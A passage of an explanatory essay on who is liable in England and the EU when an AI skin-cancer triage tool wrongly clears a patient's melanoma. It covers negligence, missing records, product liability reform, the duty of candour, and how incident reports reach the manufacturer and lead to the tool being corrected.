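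However, Berz thinks there may be no duty to warn if nobody has tested the tool on people like the patient and nobody knows of a problem. This avoids burdening patients with every abstract doubt, but it favours a manufacturer that never checks its results by age over one that checks and publishes poor results. A better rule would treat the lack of testing as material when there is good reason to expect worse results, such as training images that include few older people.

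Joan would have to show that the warning would have changed what happened, perhaps because she would have insisted on a proper examination. Her complaint about the missing questions is easier to prove. The expectation that patients should know when AI is used does not by itself create a claim for damages.

### Missing records and opaque tools

Joan has to prove her case, but the practice and the manufacturer hold most of the evidence. English lawyers sometimes argue that an accident "speaks for itself", meaning that a court can infer carelessness unless the defendant explains what happened. Berz doubts that this argument will often work for AI, because even a good tool makes mistakes and several organisations may share control of it.

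Missing records give patients a more promising argument. In *Keefe* (2010), the Court of Appeal judged a worker's evidence of noise more favourably because his employer had failed to make the noise measurements that the law required. In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), a court refused to draw the inference the patient wanted from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz concludes that a court is most likely to help a patient when the defendant had a duty to keep the missing record and the duty was meant to preserve that kind of information.

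Joan can use this argument against the GP's notes. Doctors must record relevant findings, so if the notes contain nothing about growth or bleeding, a judge may readily accept Helen's evidence that nobody asked. The argument is weaker for a missing software score, because UK law does not specifically require medical software to log its outputs. A practice that deleted the score after receiving Helen's complaint would be in much more trouble than one whose system never stored it.

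Berz extends the argument to opaque models, so that a defendant could not benefit from using a tool that nobody can explain. This is fair if the practice could have kept the photograph, the score and a note of how the GP used them. It is harder to blame the practice for not disclosing the model's inner workings, which it never had. Recording the tool's version and the reasons for following or overriding it, as NHS Resolution advises, would also protect the practice if the GP had been careful.

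### Product liability in the UK

If nobody at the practice was negligent, Joan's best hope may be the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for injuries caused by defective products without requiring proof of fault. But the Act was written for physical goods, and Clyde & Co think AI built into radiology equipment might be covered while a chatbot might not. It would be strange if Joan's rights depended on whether the manufacturer sold its model inside a camera or offered it through a website.

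She would still have to show a defect, which under the Act means that the product is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. One missed cancer does not establish this, since a manufacturer that advertised a sensitivity of 95% has told its customers to expect the tool to miss one cancer in 20. Joan would have a stronger case if she showed that the tool's real sensitivity was lower, or that it returned "low risk" for changing patches without warning the GP that it had no information about their history.

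The Act also normally bars claims more than ten years after the producer supplied the product, which matters for cancers and other diseases that take years to appear. NHS Resolution warns its members that product liability law may not cover delayed harm. It advises them to make manufacturers carry adequate insurance and agree in advance how the NHS can recover its costs.

Reform has started, but it won't come in time to help Joan. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened its *Product liability* consultation on 8 October 2026 and will close it on 14 January 2027. It provisionally proposes that product liability law should cover software and AI, however the producer supplies them. It also proposes a presumption of defect where proof is exceptionally difficult, and a 25-year limit for harm that stays hidden. The Commission expects to publish its final report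 in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to change the law.

### The new EU rules

The EU is further ahead. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive that covers software, including AI. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* notes that the directive applies only to products placed on the market after that date. If Joan lived in Dublin and the practice had used its tool since 2025, the old rules would generally still apply, unless a later software change was substantial enough for the law to treat the tool as a new product.

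Under the new rules, a patient who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. This is the strongest way yet for someone in Helen's position to get information the company has chosen not to publish, such as results by age or a list of known failures.

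A court must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence as ordered;
- the patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

If a defect is established and the harm is of a kind that it typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If the technology is so complex that the patient would face excessive difficulty in proving her case even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the court then presumes it.

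The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show that a dermatologist given the same photograph would also have cleared Joan, or that her cancer had already spread by the day of the appointment. The rule for complex cases may also help less than it seems, because courts have yet to decide how much easier it is to show that a defect is "likely" than to prove it in the ordinary way. Disclosure is probably the more valuable change, because it gives patients evidence about what went wrong, and a company that expects to hand over its subgroup results has a reason to fix poor performance early.

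### What the National Commission heard and recommended

In late 2025, members of the National Commission agreed that unclear liability was a "significant blocker" to the adoption of AI in healthcare, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. In the Commission's call for evidence, between 77% and 88% of respondents, depending on the group, thought the law on liability had gaps.

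The respondents disagreed on how to fill the gaps. According to the MHRA's (2026) summary of the 761 responses, some wanted the clinician to be liable when AI contributes to harm, others the healthcare provider, and others the manufacturer. Many favoured dividing liability according to what each had done. These are the views of people who chose to respond, but a worry shared by patients, clinicians and companies deserves attention.

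The call for evidence can be consistent with the taskforce's finding that existing law is adequate for most disputes, though the two seem to conflict. A judge can always decide a case by applying established principles, but a hospital buying a tool wants to know who would be liable before anybody is hurt. The law also leaves it unclear whether software is a product, and judges may not be able to resolve that.

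In September 2026, the Commission recommended a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct duties. According to HTN, contracts between manufacturers and providers should set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff do not carry the full burden once a tool is in use. The Commission also wants better incident reporting and fines for manufacturers that break the law. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026), the Commission also recommended public access to safety information.

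Contracts are the most practical of these measures because providers can use them without a change in the law. A GP practice could require the manufacturer to keep scores for ten years, answer questions about a disputed output within a week, and help find affected patients after a fault. A small practice has little bargaining power, so the NHS should negotiate such terms nationally. Joan could enforce these terms only if the contract gave her that right.

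The recommendation on redress is vaguer. It concerns only care below a reasonable standard, so it does not cover a patient whose GP reasonably trusted a wrong output. Berz suggests considering no-fault compensation in some areas of medicine where nobody can work out who was responsible. Such a scheme would help this patient, at a cost to the taxpayer or the industry, but it would also need a separate way to make manufacturers correct their tools.

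When the Commission published its recommendations, the government said only that a response would follow. The Health Research Authority reported on 6 October 2026 that the government had accepted all 44 recommendations. Burges Salmon noted that acceptance did not itself change the law, and Mills & Reeve said the full implementation roadmap was due in spring 2027.

### What the practice must tell Joan

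The practice should explain what happened without waiting for a lawyer's letter. Healthcare providers in England have a statutory duty of candour. For a GP practice, it applies when an unintended or unexpected incident in a patient's care appears to have caused one of several kinds of serious harm, which include a shortened life expectancy and a need for further treatment to prevent such harm. A missed melanoma that has grown deeper would probably qualify.

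The practice must then tell Joan as soon as reasonably practicable, give her a truthful account of what it knows, apologise, say what further enquiries it will make, and confirm all this in writing. The duty applies even if nobody was at fault, and an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence.

An honest account would have to mention the tool, since the GP relied on it. But if nobody connects the melanoma with the "low risk" result from six months earlier, Joan may get a sincere apology for the late diagnosis with no mention of the tool. The hospital that diagnoses the cancer may not know about that result, so the practice should check for an earlier result from the tool whenever it receives a skin cancer diagnosis.

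### From one complaint to a corrected tool

Compensating Joan does not protect other patients. Her case has to pass through several organisations to do that, and it can stall at each one.

**The local incident report.** Practice staff should record the incident on Learn from Patient Safety Events, the NHS's national system. They will probably describe it as a delayed diagnosis, because that is what they saw. Unless they also name the tool and its version, anyone who later searches for software problems may miss the report. They should attach the tool's output and keep the original photograph.

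**The Yellow Card.** Staff should also report the incident to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme, and Helen can do so herself. Mondaq reported that many clinicians don't know the scheme covers AI devices. Others may not think there is a device failure to report, because the software ran normally and gave its answer on time. A link beside every result to a report form with the product and version already filled in would solve much of this problem. The Commission's call to improve the scheme will achieve little if a report still takes a busy GP twenty minutes.

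**The manufacturer's investigation.** The MHRA normally passes a device report to the manufacturer, which must investigate serious incidents. The company can run Joan's photograph through the tool again, check the image quality and look for similar cases. It may then reply that the tool performed as expected, since the company never claimed that the tool would find every cancer.

That reply could be correct for Joan even if the tool has a serious problem that nobody has noticed. Suppose GPs in one region use the tool on 100 people with skin cancer. At a sensitivity of 95%, it should miss about 5. If an update reduces its sensitivity to 88%, it will miss about 12. There is only a 0.4% chance of 12 or more misses if the sensitivity is still 95%, so anyone who could see all 12 would have good reason to suspect the update. But if people report only one miss in ten, the expected number of reports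 rises from 0.5 to 1.2, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

Manufacturers in Great Britain must look for such trends, but they too can count only the misses they hear about. So reports need to be combined with routine checks of whether the tool had cleared people later diagnosed with cancer. A single report is most useful when it identifies a cause, such as the tool giving a result without asking whether the patch had bled. If the report records only that the tool missed a melanoma, the manufacturer doesn't know what to fix.

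**Correction or withdrawal.** If the manufacturer finds a fault, it might retrain the model, lower the threshold, add a question about bleeding, exclude certain patches, or withdraw the product. The MHRA can intervene if the company does too little. Each remedy needs testing. For example, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 would have flagged Joan, who scored 0.07, but would also send more healthy people for tests. Adding the question about bleeding would probably cost less and work better.

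When a manufacturer corrects a diagnostic tool, it sends a safety notice to its customers, but it usually has no way to contact patients. Each practice therefore has to work out which patients the old version cleared and which of them need to be reassessed. This can be done for software that calculates a risk. In 2016, practices had to identify patients with wrong scores and review their treatment after a fault in a heart-risk calculator built into a widely used GP record system.

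Joan's practice could do the same if it had kept each patient's score and software version. It could start with patients who scored between 0.05 and 0.10 and ask them whether the patch had changed. If it had kept only the words "low risk", it would have to contact everyone the tool had cleared, 7,925 people in the earlier example. A practice facing that many calls might instead put a notice on its website, which would be least likely to reach the patients who seldom question a result.
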